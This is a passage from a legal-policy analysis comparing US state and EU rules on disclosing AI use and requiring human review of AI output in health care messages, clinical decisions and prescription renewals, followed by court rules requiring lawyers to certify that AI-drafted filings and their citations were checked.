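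The main objection to the exemption is that it encourages nominal review. Metnick and colleagues advise clinics to keep clinician review from becoming a rubber stamp, and mention concerns that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security. AB 3030 gives a busy clinic no reason to read AI output more closely than it must to drop the notice.

It is hard to say how much reading the exemption requires. The California Legislature defined eight terms in the act, including "clinic" and "physician's office", but not "read and reviewed". The act does not require the reviewer to open the chart, compare the message with the laboratory report or keep a record of the check. "Reviewed" presumably means something more than "read", since the act uses both words, but a regulator would have little else to go on. The clinic could plausibly claim the exemption even for each of the forty drafts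 Dr T deals with between appointments.

AB 3030 gives providers some incentive to review AI output, which is better than none. But a glance qualifies for the same exemption from the disclosure requirement as a careful check, and because the law neither defines review nor requires a record of it, the state would struggle to tell the two apart.

### Texas requires both review and disclosure

One of two relevant Texas laws, *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 1, 2025, lets health care practitioners use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommending a diagnosis or course of treatment from a patient's medical record. Practitioners must act within the scope of their licence, comply with other laws on AI, and review all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. A separate subsection requires them to tell patients that they use AI. Reviewing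 the records does not exempt them from this duty, because review is already a condition of using AI.

As introduced in the Texas Legislature, the bill required practitioners to check that AI-derived information was accurate for the particular patient before entering it in the record, but it contained no duty to disclose. Legislators later added the disclosure requirement and replaced this fairly specific check with a reference to the board's standards. California seems to have done the opposite with disclosure, removing a notice during drafting.

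SB 1188 does not specify how physicians should make the disclosure, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*. In *New Texas laws require AI disclosure in healthcare*, the law firm Hendershot Cowart reads the law as allowing either speech or writing. The practitioner has to disclose the "use of that technology", so one general statement to each patient might be enough, with no label on individual messages.

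Agencies may discipline a practitioner who violates SB 1188 three or more times. The attorney general can also seek civil penalties of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one. The limit rises to $250,000 if someone knowingly used protected health information for financial gain.

Texas's HB 149, in force since January 1, 2026, defines AI much more broadly than California's law, which focuses on generative AI. The enrolled bill, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, including predictions and recommendations. This covers risk scores as well as written messages. Under the codified rules, in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a provider who uses such a system in relation to a health care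 service or treatment must give the patient a disclosure no later than the day the service or treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and in plain language, and it may not use a dark pattern (a design that manipulates people's choices). The provider must make the disclosure even if it would be obvious to a reasonable person that AI is involved, but can do so through a hyperlink to a separate web page.

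The health care rule is awkwardly drafted because it borrows a disclosure that the same section requires of government agencies. Someone could therefore argue that only public providers have to give it. The Texas Academy of Family Physicians' *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use* treats both Texas laws as binding on physicians in general. This is probably the better reading, because the health care rule refers to "the provider of the service or treatment" without limiting it to public bodies. The borrowed disclosure is also a poor fit because it is supposed to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system, and a patient who reads a message from Dr T is not interacting with the tool that drafted it in any ordinary sense.

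Only the attorney general, not patients, can bring a case under HB 149, and only after giving the provider 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the provider could have fixed and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not.

Texas would treat the reviewed potassium message differently. If the software proposed the repeat test, SB 1188 and HB 149 both require disclosure, however carefully Dr T checked the proposal. If Dr T chose the test and the software only put the decision into plain words, SB 1188 probably does not apply, since nobody used AI for a diagnostic purpose, but HB 149 probably does.

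The patient may have received the disclosure months earlier, as a link among the forms for a first visit. It need not identify which messages AI wrote or mention that Dr T read this one. Patients in Texas do not have to infer anything from the absence of a notice, but such a general notice does little to help them judge a particular message.

### Notes and therapy sessions in other states

Rhode Island also requires both notice and review, for the narrower use of ambient AI scribes, which record a patient's visit and generate a clinical note for the provider to review (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026). JUCM calls Rhode Island the first state with a law aimed specifically at these tools. The law took effect on June 22, 2026, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026).

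Rhode Island's law, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Rhode Island's new AI and healthcare privacy law* (2026), requires providers who document visits with AI to notify their patients and "review the AI-generated documentation for accuracy after the visit". Unlike AB 3030, it specifies what the review is for. JUCM adds that patients must have a way to opt out, but the law's 43-word operative section contains no such requirement. Clinics will probably notify patients at the visit, before the note exists, so the notice can include a promise of review but cannot confirm that one took place.

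In mental health care, some states require consent rather than notice alone. A second Rhode Island act, in force since the same day, requires written consent to use AI in recorded therapy sessions (Nixon Peabody, *Rhode Island joins states regulating AI in healthcare*, 2026). Maine's HB 2082, dated April 8, 2026, similarly requires mental health professionals to obtain consent before using ambient listening or other AI recording tools (Holland & Knight, 2026). JUCM also lists Arizona among the states with disclosure rules for behavioral health, and Utah among those that rely on a broader AI disclosure law.

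It makes sense that later review does not replace consent to a recording. A therapist who checks the AI's note can correct a wrong date or a misheard word, but by then the software has already recorded the session, which may be what the patient objects to. Patients can also realistically refuse, because a therapist can take notes by hand, so these rules meet the condition that Spector-Bagdady and London set for asking for consent at all.

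### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has a review exemption similar to California's, but it applies to published text. Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, AI-written text published on a matter of public interest needs a label unless a human has reviewed it or exercised editorial control, and somebody holds editorial responsibility. The rule has applied since August 2, 2026, two weeks after the European Commission issued its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

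A hospital's public web page about high potassium would probably come under the rule, because the European Commission counts public health as a matter of public interest. To publish an AI-written page without a label, the hospital would need a proper review, which the guidelines define as a "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. These reviewers must at least check the facts. Spell-checking and review by another AI system do not qualify. The hospital should also make it easy to find the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility.

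California requires a licensed reviewer but does not define the review, while the European guidelines define the review but do not require a licensed reviewer. The European approach seems better at preventing reviews in name only, since a licence does not show that anyone checked a fact. It also gives readers someone to contact, although readers who see no label still have to infer that a review took place.

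Neither the guidelines nor the accompanying code of practice is binding, but both matter in practice. The European Commission announced the code on June 10 in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* (2026) reports that around 190 organizations had signed it by July 31, and that regulators are likely to look more closely at those that have not. Under the code, a publisher that relies on the editorial exception needs documented workflows and cannot merely assert that a review happened. Fines for breaking the transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

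None of this governs Dr T's message to one patient. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* exclude private professional correspondence from "published" text, and give a consultant's AI-assisted advice to a client as an example. The exclusion fits the purpose of Article 50, which the guidelines present as a response to misinformation and manipulation at scale, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception. A mistaken blood-test message can do serious harm, but it reaches only one patient.

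Other parts of Article 50 apply to health care but don't require a notice for this patient. Under Article 50(1), developers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A patient who uses a clinic's chatbot should therefore get an AI-use notice. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *European Commission publishes guideline on transparency obligations under AI Act* that the exception for obvious AI covers systems that support diagnoses and suggest treatments, if they are intended only for trained health professionals. The doctor knows that the recommendation comes from software, and the patient never uses the system.

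Article 50(2) requires developers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. For systems already on the market, that duty began only on December 2, 2026. Patients would not normally see such a mark. The code also exempts texts under roughly 150 words from watermarking, a limit several times the length of the potassium message. The AI Act's separate duties for high-risk systems may still apply to medical software.

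### The laws compared

The laws differ on whether a clinic must still tell a patient that AI was used once a person has reviewed the message, but none of the provisions compared here requires the clinic to say that a qualified person checked it.

| Law | Trigger | Effect of review | What the patient sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | A hospital, clinic or physician's office sends an AI-generated message about the patient's health | Removes the notice and the contact instructions | An AI-use notice and contact instructions if no licensed person reviewed the message; otherwise neither |
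| Texas SB 1188 | A practitioner uses AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations | None; review is compulsory too | A spoken or written disclosure that the practitioner uses AI |
| Texas HB 149 | A provider uses AI in relation to a health care service or treatment | None | A plain-language disclosure by the first day of service, possibly through a link |
| Rhode Island S 2570 | A provider uses AI to document a visit | None; review is compulsory too | A notice that AI is documenting the visit |
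| Rhode Island S 2197 and Maine HB 2082 | A mental health professional uses AI to record or in a recorded session | None; the patient must consent first | A request for consent |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Someone publishes AI-generated or AI-manipulated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest | Removes the label if someone also holds editorial responsibility | A label on unreviewed public text; nothing on a private message |

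## Laws that reserve medical decisions for licensed people

Several states now reserve certain medical decisions for licensed people. Such a law can apply without requiring anyone to tell the patient who made the decision, though a patient who knew the law could infer that it was a human. States are passing more health AI laws, but not all of them concern who makes decisions. According to Tanner, the count of 33 new ones in 2026 runs to the end of July, so it excludes everything that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed on September 30.

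### Insurance denials

California's SB 1120, in force since January 1, 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on the ground that the patient doesn't medically need it. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may make that decision. That person must consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. California already had a similar rule for human reviewers, so SB 1120 mainly stops insurers from using an algorithm to avoid it.

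If Dr T prescribes a drug that lowers potassium and the insurer's software flags the request as unnecessary, the software can pass the request to a reviewer but cannot refuse it. It can apparently approve a request with no human involved, since the ban covers only decisions that go against the patient. The competence requirement is stricter than requiring only a licence, so it should exclude the dermatologist who is out of practice with potassium problems.

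California law requires the insurer to write to the patient with its reasons for a denial and the criteria it used. When it writes to the doctor, it must also give the name and telephone number of the professional responsible for the decision. This duty to name the professional is older than SB 1120 and is not specific to AI. A patient can ask Dr T for the name, but it will not show whether the reviewer studied the file or agreed with the software in a few seconds.

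### Three versions of AB 1979

AB 1979 extends the idea from insurers to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices. Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. Legislators changed its main requirement twice before it passed. The right-hand column below shows roughly what a clinic following each version could truthfully tell every patient whose care involved such software.

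| Version | Central duty | What the clinic could say |
|---|---|---|
| April 9 | Do not use AI to replace a licensed professional's judgment | "AI did not take over your clinician's judgment." |
| April 23 | Base no clinical decision solely on the software, and ensure that a professional exercises independent judgment when approving one | "A professional reviewed and approved this decision." |
| July 2 and as signed | Take reasonable steps to ensure that a professional retains the ability to exercise independent judgment | "A professional was able to disagree with the software." |

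The California Nurses Association, which sponsored the bill, argued that software holds no licence, owes patients no duty, and cannot face discipline from a licensing board for its mistakes. The first version covered assessing patients, teaching them about their condition, and handing them over from one professional to another. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979* (2026) records the objections. A coalition that included Kaiser Permanente and Epic, which makes medical record software, argued that the word "replace" was so vague that the bill would amount to a ban on AI in health care. The California Medical Association complained that the bill would prohibit even tools that a physician directly supervised. It had sponsored SB 1120, so it seems to have objected to limits on the tools that doctors themselves use rather than to reserving decisions for doctors.

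The opponents overstated their case a little, because a tool that a physician supervises does not obviously replace the physician's judgment. But they had a point about the list of duties. Software that drafts discharge instructions also selects what to include, which a nurse would otherwise do. Under the April 9 wording, a hospital could not easily tell whether that was assistance or replacement.

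The committee proposed the second version to meet these concerns. It replaced the flat ban with a ban on relying "solely" on AI, so AI could do most of the work on a decision if something else also supported it. That requirement is easy to meet, since a doctor who glances at the chart has arguably added something. The second half of the duty was more demanding, because it required a licensed professional to exercise independent judgment when reviewing and approving the decision. This version came closest to a statement of human authority, because it required a human act each time, which the clinic could have reported to the patient.

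The July version dropped this requirement by changing "exercises" to "retains the ability to exercise", so a clinic could meet the wording even if nobody used that ability. The clinic also no longer had to ensure that the ability was retained, only to take reasonable steps towards it.

It is less clear who asked for the July change, but opposition to the bill softened around the same time. In its analysis of the April 23 version, the Medical Board of California listed the California Medical Association as opposed unless amended, and Kaiser and the California Chamber of Commerce as opposed outright. In its analysis of the July version, the board no longer listed the medical association and listed the other two as opposed unless amended. The hospitals ended up neutral, according to the California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026). The concessions probably went to the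 organizations that employ clinicians and buy the software.

Legislators also dropped a penalty from the April 23 version, which treated violations as unfair competition, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 each, and referred to the enforcement rules for hospitals and clinics. The signed text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces, sets no fine. It puts violations by physicians under the medical boards and lets licensing boards seek an injunction against unlicensed practice. These enforcement provisions are an odd fit because the duty to take reasonable steps falls on the institution. Regulators keep any other powers they have, so they may still be able to act against a hospital.

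In return, the July version added a ban on using AI to "independently perform" any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person. The ban may add little, because the Medical Board of California already takes the position that only a licensed natural person may practise medicine in the state, and that AI may not diagnose or treat.

### AB 1979 and the potassium message

The signed law defines a clinical decision support system as AI whose predictions, recommendations or analysis aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. A tool that proposes repeating the potassium test in two weeks fits this definition, so the clinic must take reasonable steps so that Dr T can still make an independent judgment. Dr T presumably needs access to the chart, permission to edit the draft and time to think.

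If Dr T approves forty drafts in the ten minutes between two appointments, the clinic could argue that Dr T was free to change any of them. A regulator could reply that Dr T had no real ability to judge forty drafts in that time. Both readings are plausible, and the act doesn't define "reasonable steps". The clinic's defense would have been weaker under the April 23 wording, because Dr T plainly had not exercised judgment on most of the drafts.

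Mia Bonta, the bill's author, said in her statement to the committee that having a human involved is "not a panacea". She cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had support from a systematically biased model. Those clinicians could presumably still disagree with the model, so the ability to disagree may not be enough.

Suppose instead that the tool sends the message without human review. The April 23 version counted educating a patient about a health problem as a clinical decision, so a professional would have had to approve even the sentence explaining the 5.4 result. The signed definition excludes patient education unless the task requires a licence, so the tool could probably send the explanation automatically, with the notice that AB 3030 requires for unreviewed messages. It is less clear whether the tool could also send the advice to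 wait two weeks. If choosing the date of a repeat test requires a licence, the tool isn't allowed to do it independently, and a clinic might have to hold back that sentence while the software sends the other two.

The ban on independent performance could also apply to software that works well without a doctor. The Advanced Medical Technology Association warned the committee that the bill might conflict with federal rules on medical devices. The signed section has no exemption for products that the Food and Drug Administration has authorized. IDx-DR, which screens eyes without a clinician, arguably performs a clinical function independently. A court might decide that federal law prevails, or that screening followed by referral does not need a licence. Until then, a clinic would probably be legally safer having an eye doctor confirm the results, even if that made them no more accurate.

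AB 1979 doesn't require anyone to tell the patient who decided, or that software took part. Neither does the state's Medical Practice Act, according to the Medical Board of California. The board advises consumers to verify that whoever they are dealing with has a current licence, which helps if they have a name to look up.

### Protection for clinicians who disagree

A nurse who expects to lose her job for overriding the software has only a limited ability to exercise judgment. According to the digest on CalMatters, AB 2575, by Liz Ortega, would have made it state policy that workers in direct patient care are free to use their professional judgment, and would have barred employers from retaliating against them. Workers could have complained to the Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment laws.

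AB 2575 would also have removed a defense that companies could use to shift blame to clinicians. Suppose that faulty software recommends a dose, the nurse gives it and the patient is harmed. The company that made the software could argue that the nurse's failure to override it was a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the legal link between the company's conduct and the injury. This defense matters to any law that keeps a human in charge, because the more firmly a statute declares that the clinician decides, the easier it is for the company to blame the clinician.

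The bill also included a notice, mainly for staff. As described in the California Assembly's *AB 2575* (2026), clinics would have had to tell any professional "or other person" who used such a system or viewed its output that, among other things, workers providing care may override it. A notice about that right was clearly not written for patients, although "other person", read literally, might cover a patient who saw the output in an online portal. Even then, the notice would not have told the patient whether anyone had overridden the system.

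Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on the day he signed AB 1979. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a blog post by the physician Azra Bihorac, summarizes his veto message, in which he objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards beyond that office's expertise. The objection is fair for one part of the bill, because an employment regulator would find it hard to judge whether an override was medically appropriate, though a medical board could have advised on it. Newsom did not discuss the superseding-cause provision in the message, so his view of it is unknown.

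*On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had pressed for. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, welcomed the result but said there was still work to do on human oversight of AI in health care. AB 1979 may still achieve part of what AB 2575 would have done. A hospital that punishes nurses for overriding an alert has arguably failed to take reasonable steps to preserve their judgment, but a nurse would have to persuade a regulator of that after being punished, without the protection AB 2575 would have given her.

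### Therapy in Illinois and California

Illinois reserves more for humans than California does, in a narrower field. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy or offer it to the public. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, and for supplementary tasks such as preparing notes, as long as they take full responsibility for the output. They may not let AI:

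- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- communicate with clients as part of therapy;
- produce treatment plans or recommendations that the therapist has not reviewed and approved;
- detect emotions or mental states.

The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The act exempts religious counseling, peer support, and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. A general chatbot that people confide in may therefore fall outside the act, depending on how the company presents the product.

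Before a therapist uses AI on a recorded or transcribed session, the client must receive written notice of the AI and its purpose, and must consent. Agreeing to general terms of use does not count as consent. The act does not require a similar notice when the therapist types up the session by hand and asks AI to suggest a treatment plan. The therapist must review and approve that plan, but the client may never learn that AI proposed it. Still, clients in Illinois can infer more than patients in California can. If their provider follows the law, they know they are talking to a human, because Illinois prohibits AI from conducting the conversation.

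California's SB 903 would have introduced similar rules. It would have barred licensed professionals from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or detect emotions, according to GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026). The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903* (2026) describes an April draft that required a licensed professional to review and approve any diagnosis or treatment plan from AI. Clients would have had to consent before AI recorded a session, so they would have learned about the AI from the request, but not who made any later decision.

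Steve Padilla, the senator who wrote the bill, said that AI could be a tool for professionals but "cannot be the professional itself". The sponsors included the state's associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). Both professions could lose work to chatbots, as could the nurses behind AB 1979. They may be right about safety, but laws that reserve work for licensed people also protect their incomes, and the two motives are hard to separate.

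SB 903 passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0 in its final votes, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). The dispute over the bill was about screening, the short assessment used to decide what sort of help a person needs and how soon. The bill would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a professional to interpret the result. Canadian Lawyer's *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* quotes TechNet, a group of technology companies, as saying that this requirement put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of tools that help people reach care faster, at a time when every county was short of behavioral health workers.

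Newsom vetoed the bill for similar reasons. According to Bihorac's summary of the veto message, Newsom considered the restrictions too broad, including the requirement for direct approval of routine screening determinations, and invited more work on other ways to preserve professional judgment. His objection is strongest where the result only decides which waiting list a person joins, and weaker where the questionnaire asks about suicide, since a wrong score there could do far more harm than waiting a day for a therapist to read it. A narrower bill could have required human review only for questionnaires that ask about suicide.

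### Software that implies it has a licence

California has long prohibited people without a licence from using titles such as "M.D." that suggest they have one. AB 489, in force since January 1, 2026, applies those prohibitions to companies that develop or deploy AI, covering both how they advertise their products and how the products work. It also bans any term, letter or phrase that implies a licensed human is providing the AI's care, advice, reports or assessments. Each use of a prohibited term, letter or phrase is a separate violation, and the licensing boards enforce the act.

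A chatbot that introduces itself as "Dr Ana, your kidney specialist" would violate AB 489, while "Ana, an AI assistant" would probably be fine. The law prohibits false statements of human authority, but it doesn't require true ones or a notice that AI was used. An unsigned message contains no prohibited phrase, even if the patient assumes a doctor wrote it.

AB 489 is harder to apply to notices that mention both AI and a doctor. If a clinic's software adds "reviewed by Dr T" to messages that Dr T never opened, the notice misleads patients about whether a doctor checked the advice. But the clinic could argue that the notice presents AI as the provider of the advice and Dr T only as a checker. The phrase probably still implies that a licensed person vouches for the assessment. If Dr T did open the message, however briefly, AB 489 would be of little use against the notice, because the law addresses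 who appears to be providing the advice and sets no standard for how carefully that person must check it.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has moved in the opposite direction by relaxing its rules for one company. A refill usually needs only a pharmacist, but renewing a prescription that has run out generally requires a licensed prescriber. Tanner explains that patients can struggle to see one, particularly where clinicians are scarce, and that Doctronic's chatbot is meant to help with this. The program's three phases move the decision gradually from the physician to the software:

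| Phase | Who authorizes the renewal | A notice that would be true |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 patients | A physician, before the order reaches the pharmacy | "A physician approved this renewal." |
| Next 1,000 patients | The software; a physician reviews every decision afterwards | "AI approved this renewal. A physician will check it later." |
| After that | The software; physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month | "AI approved this renewal. A physician may never see it." |

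Doctronic does not have to give patients any of these notices. The AI-use notice it must give them is apparently the same in every phase. It is accurate throughout, but patients cannot learn from it when the physician stops approving orders in advance, which is the change they would most want to hear about.

Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told Tanner that even renewals carry some risk, because a worrying lab result might lead a provider to adjust or stop a drug. Suppose the program covers lisinopril, and the patient with a potassium level of 5.4 asks the chatbot to renew it. In the first phase, a physician could notice the potassium result before the pharmacy receives the order, if the result is in the file. In the second, the patient might have been taking the tablets for days before anyone looked. In the third, the chance that a physician would look at all is at most one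 in ten, unless the software or the pharmacist raised a concern.

Cases like this help explain why the Utah Medical Licensing Board called in April 2026 for the program to be suspended. The state kept it going, and in November it was still in its first phase. For now, Utah's patients have the human decision that the board wanted, but only because of the program's schedule, and the agreement allows that to change without a new law.

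Patients have good reason to assume that the prescriber named on a prescription decided they should have the drug. In Utah, prescriptions would still carry a physician's name in the later phases, after the software had taken over that decision. Even now, the named physician might not be the reviewer. A California clinic probably could not copy the later phases once AB 1979 takes effect, because the software would be renewing prescriptions independently.

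## Certifying to a court that a person has checked

A lawyer's name on a court filing carries a legal promise, but a patient in Utah can't count on the same from the name on a prescription. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers civil cases in federal trial courts, anyone who signs a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe the law supports its arguments and that evidence supports its factual claims or probably will. A judge can punish a signer who skipped the inquiry. A signature therefore meant that a person vouched for the filing long before generative AI existed, and it covers every sentence, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

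Many courts now require more of filers, but their requirements differ. Some make the filer disclose the use of AI and certify that a person checked its output. Others make the filer vouch for accuracy without mentioning AI, or impose a duty to verify but require no statement.

### Invented citations

Courts worry mainly about hallucination, the tendency of AI systems to produce false information that looks plausible. For example, a chatbot can supply a name, volume number and quotation for a case that doesn't exist. The Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel warned in *In re* (2025), a general order on AI in court submissions, that these tools lack the guarantees of accuracy that legal writing requires.

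In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known early case, one New York lawyer researched a filing with ChatGPT and a colleague signed it without looking up the cases. The judge sanctioned both under Rule 11. Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough* treats this as proof that courts need no special rule for AI. It adds a Colorado example from November 2023, when a disciplinary judge suspended a lawyer for filing fictitious citations from ChatGPT without verifying them. Both cases show that courts can punish unchecked AI output under the old rules, but not that those rules prevent it. In *Mata*, nobody looked up the cases before filing, even though the signature carried legal penalties.

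In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), Rashonna Moore, who had no lawyer, appealed the loss of her employment discrimination case to the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado, Oklahoma and four other states. Her brief cited eleven cases that the judges could not find and two real ones that did not support her points. The court ordered her to produce the eleven cases or explain them, and to identify any AI tools, prompts and outputs she had used.

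Moore replied 17 days late. She blamed differences in citation formats and cited another case that does not exist in support. The citation led to the middle of an unrelated civil rights decision. The court upheld the ruling against her and, in the alternative, dismissed the appeal as a sanction. In any future filing with the court, she must state, under penalty of perjury, whether she used generative AI, and verify that every case she cites exists.

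Moore never admitted or denied using AI, and this did not affect the outcome. The judges wrote that inventing the citations without AI would have been worse and that the sanctions would have been the same. They called her failure to verify the citations the principal misuse, and saw nothing inherently wrong with using generative AI in legal practice. On that reasoning, a court mainly needs to know that somebody checked, and a notice that AI was used at most helps the court decide where to look.

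Certification also suits citations unusually well because other people can test the claim. A judge's clerk can look up a citation in a legal database and learn in about a minute whether the case exists, and the opposing lawyer has good reason to do the same. The patient with high potassium has no comparable way to test the claim "reviewed by Dr T".

### Judge Wang's order

Nina Wang, a federal trial judge in Colorado, requires both disclosure and certification through a standing order, a set of instructions for everyone who files in her cases. *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings* (Wang, 2025) requires an AI certification in every filing from December 1, 2025. A lawyer who didn't use AI must certify that.

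The order requires everyone who contributed to the drafting to sign, so a brief written by a partner, a junior lawyer and a paralegal seems to need three signatures. This would have helped in *Mata*, where the person who had used ChatGPT was not the person who signed. But the order's sample certifications have only "the undersigned counsel" signing, so a paralegal's signature may be unnecessary in practice.

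If AI drafted any of the filing, each signer must certify that "the filer or another human" personally reviewed the AI's language for accuracy. The other human does not have to be a lawyer, and a signer can apparently vouch for someone else's review. The order is looser on this point than California's AB 3030, which requires a licensed reviewer. The title of Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) states a stricter view. A careful paralegal may be better than a hurried partner at checking whether a case exists, but judging whether the case supports the argument is a lawyer's job.

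Signers must also certify that all legal citations refer to real authorities. This applies even to citations that a human found, if AI drafted any part of the filing. Because signers certify only that the authorities exist, the requirement would have caught Moore's eleven invented cases but not the two real ones she misdescribed. The review of AI language for accuracy should catch a misdescription that AI wrote, but not one that a lawyer wrote.

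The duty to review covers language drafted by AI "even if later edited by a human", so a lawyer who rewrites an AI draft sentence by sentence cannot treat it as ordinary human writing. This is sensible, because someone can improve a paragraph's style without looking up the case it cites. Under AB 3030, by contrast, a provider's review removes the need for an AI-use notice.

The sample wording differs slightly from the order's requirements. It names the tool (ChatGPT), adds that the client knew of its use and consented, and certifies that counsel of record "manually reviewed" all cited authority. This is stricter than "another human", because counsel of record are the lawyers formally responsible for the case. But the sample leaves out the promise that someone reviewed the AI's language for accuracy. The order offers its samples only as illustrations, and a cautious lawyer would combine the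 sample wording with the order's requirements.

Research poses a harder problem, because the order covers AI use "in preparing the filing", but the sample certification for lawyers who used no AI says only that AI "was not used to draft this filing". A lawyer could ask ChatGPT for helpful cases, copy down six and write the brief by hand. The sample certification would be literally true even if all six cases were invented. Invented citations often start with research, so this gap is significant if lawyers follow the sample instead of the first sentence of the order.

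Wang may strike a filing that lacks the certification and let the party refile it. This penalty is mild, roughly the same as for a brief in the wrong format. The more serious consequences still come from Rule 11, from a federal statute that makes lawyers pay for needlessly multiplying proceedings, and from the rules of professional ethics.

### Similar orders elsewhere

Chief Judge Scott Palk, a federal trial judge in Oklahoma, requires a statement only from people who use generative AI. His *Disclosure and Certification Requirements* requires them to disclose in the document that they used AI and to name the tool. The lawyer or unrepresented party must also certify that they have "checked the accuracy" of every portion the AI drafted, including all citations. They can't rely on another person's check, and they are responsible for the contents. This is a fuller statement of human authority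 than Wang's, because the person who checked the filing must also answer for it.

Yeary (2026) lists similar orders from other judges. Magistrate Judge Phillip Caraballo in Pennsylvania uses almost the same words as Palk, so judges have probably been copying one another. Judge Peter Weinmann in Erie County, New York, requires a certification that "a human being" has verified and reviewed the filing.

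Few of these orders specify how to check AI output. Shawnee County District Court's *DCR 3.125 Pleadings Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a local rule in Kansas, requires filers to check AI-generated material using printed law reports, traditional legal databases or "other reliable means". This seems to rule out relying on the chatbot to confirm that the cases it cited are real. Filers must also disclose the material on the first page, along with a certification that they checked it. The rule requires disclosure to the opposing party as well, who is likely to be the reader most motivated to look for errors.

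### The First Amendment challenge

In April 2026 a plaintiff in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition* asked Wang to withdraw her order from the case. The plaintiff argued that it compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, denied due process and equal protection, intruded on work product (protected material a party prepares for a lawsuit) and amounted to legislating from the bench. Wang rejected all of these arguments in one sentence, saying they "are without merit" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings*, 2026).

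The blog gives the fuller reasoning. Courts already compel many statements in briefs, including word counts, certificates that the other side has received a copy, and disclosures of who paid for an outside group's brief. They also forbid some statements, such as personal insults aimed at judges. Such rules generally do not face First Amendment scrutiny, because lawyers have only narrow freedom of speech in court. The blog leaves open whether a court could compel a statement of political viewpoint, such as the Pledge of Allegiance, but a statement about AI is very different.

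This seems right, though the ruling is weak authority. Wang was judging her own order and gave no reasons in the quoted passage, and her ruling does not bind other judges. The work-product objection probably deserved a fuller answer. Naming a tool reveals very little about a lawyer's thinking. A list of prompts could reveal the whole strategy, but Wang's order doesn't require one. The Tenth Circuit asked Moore for her prompts, but only after finding eleven cases that did not seem to exist.

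### Florida drops the AI-use notice

Florida has banned its lower courts from issuing orders like Wang's. Several of its judicial circuits had required filers to disclose AI use and certify accuracy. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) called those orders reasonable but objected to the "patchwork" of differing duties. From June 15, 2026, it replaced them with one addition to Rule 2.515, which lists what a person represents to the court by signing any filing. Signers already represented that they had read the document, that to the best of their knowledge there were good grounds for it, and that they were not filing it for delay. They now also represent that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

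The new clause doesn't mention AI and applies equally to briefs written by a chatbot, by hand or by someone without a lawyer. The signature serves as the certification, so nobody has to attach a separate certificate. Courts may still warn people about AI, but they cannot require disclosure of its use, whether through local orders, policies or a judge's own practice.

The representation about good grounds is limited to the signer's "knowledge, information, and belief", but the one about authorities has no such limit. A lawyer who honestly trusted a colleague's research would still have made a false representation if a case turned out to be invented. On a literal reading, a lawyer who mistyped a page number would have made one too. Judges don't have to punish either lawyer, since the rule says only that a court "may" impose sanctions, after notice and a chance to be heard. Sanctions range from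 a reprimand to contempt and dismissal of the case.

A person who signs a court filing in Florida certifies that they have read it and vouches for its authorities. They don't have to certify that they looked the authorities up, but they have good reason to check, because they face contempt if a cited case can't be found. The main drawback is that the judge gets no hint about which filings to examine first, but honest users of AI no longer have to attach a warning that careless ones leave off.

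In California, Santa Clara County Superior Court's *General Court and Administration Local Rules* similarly treat anyone who files a document, image or recording as certifying its accuracy.

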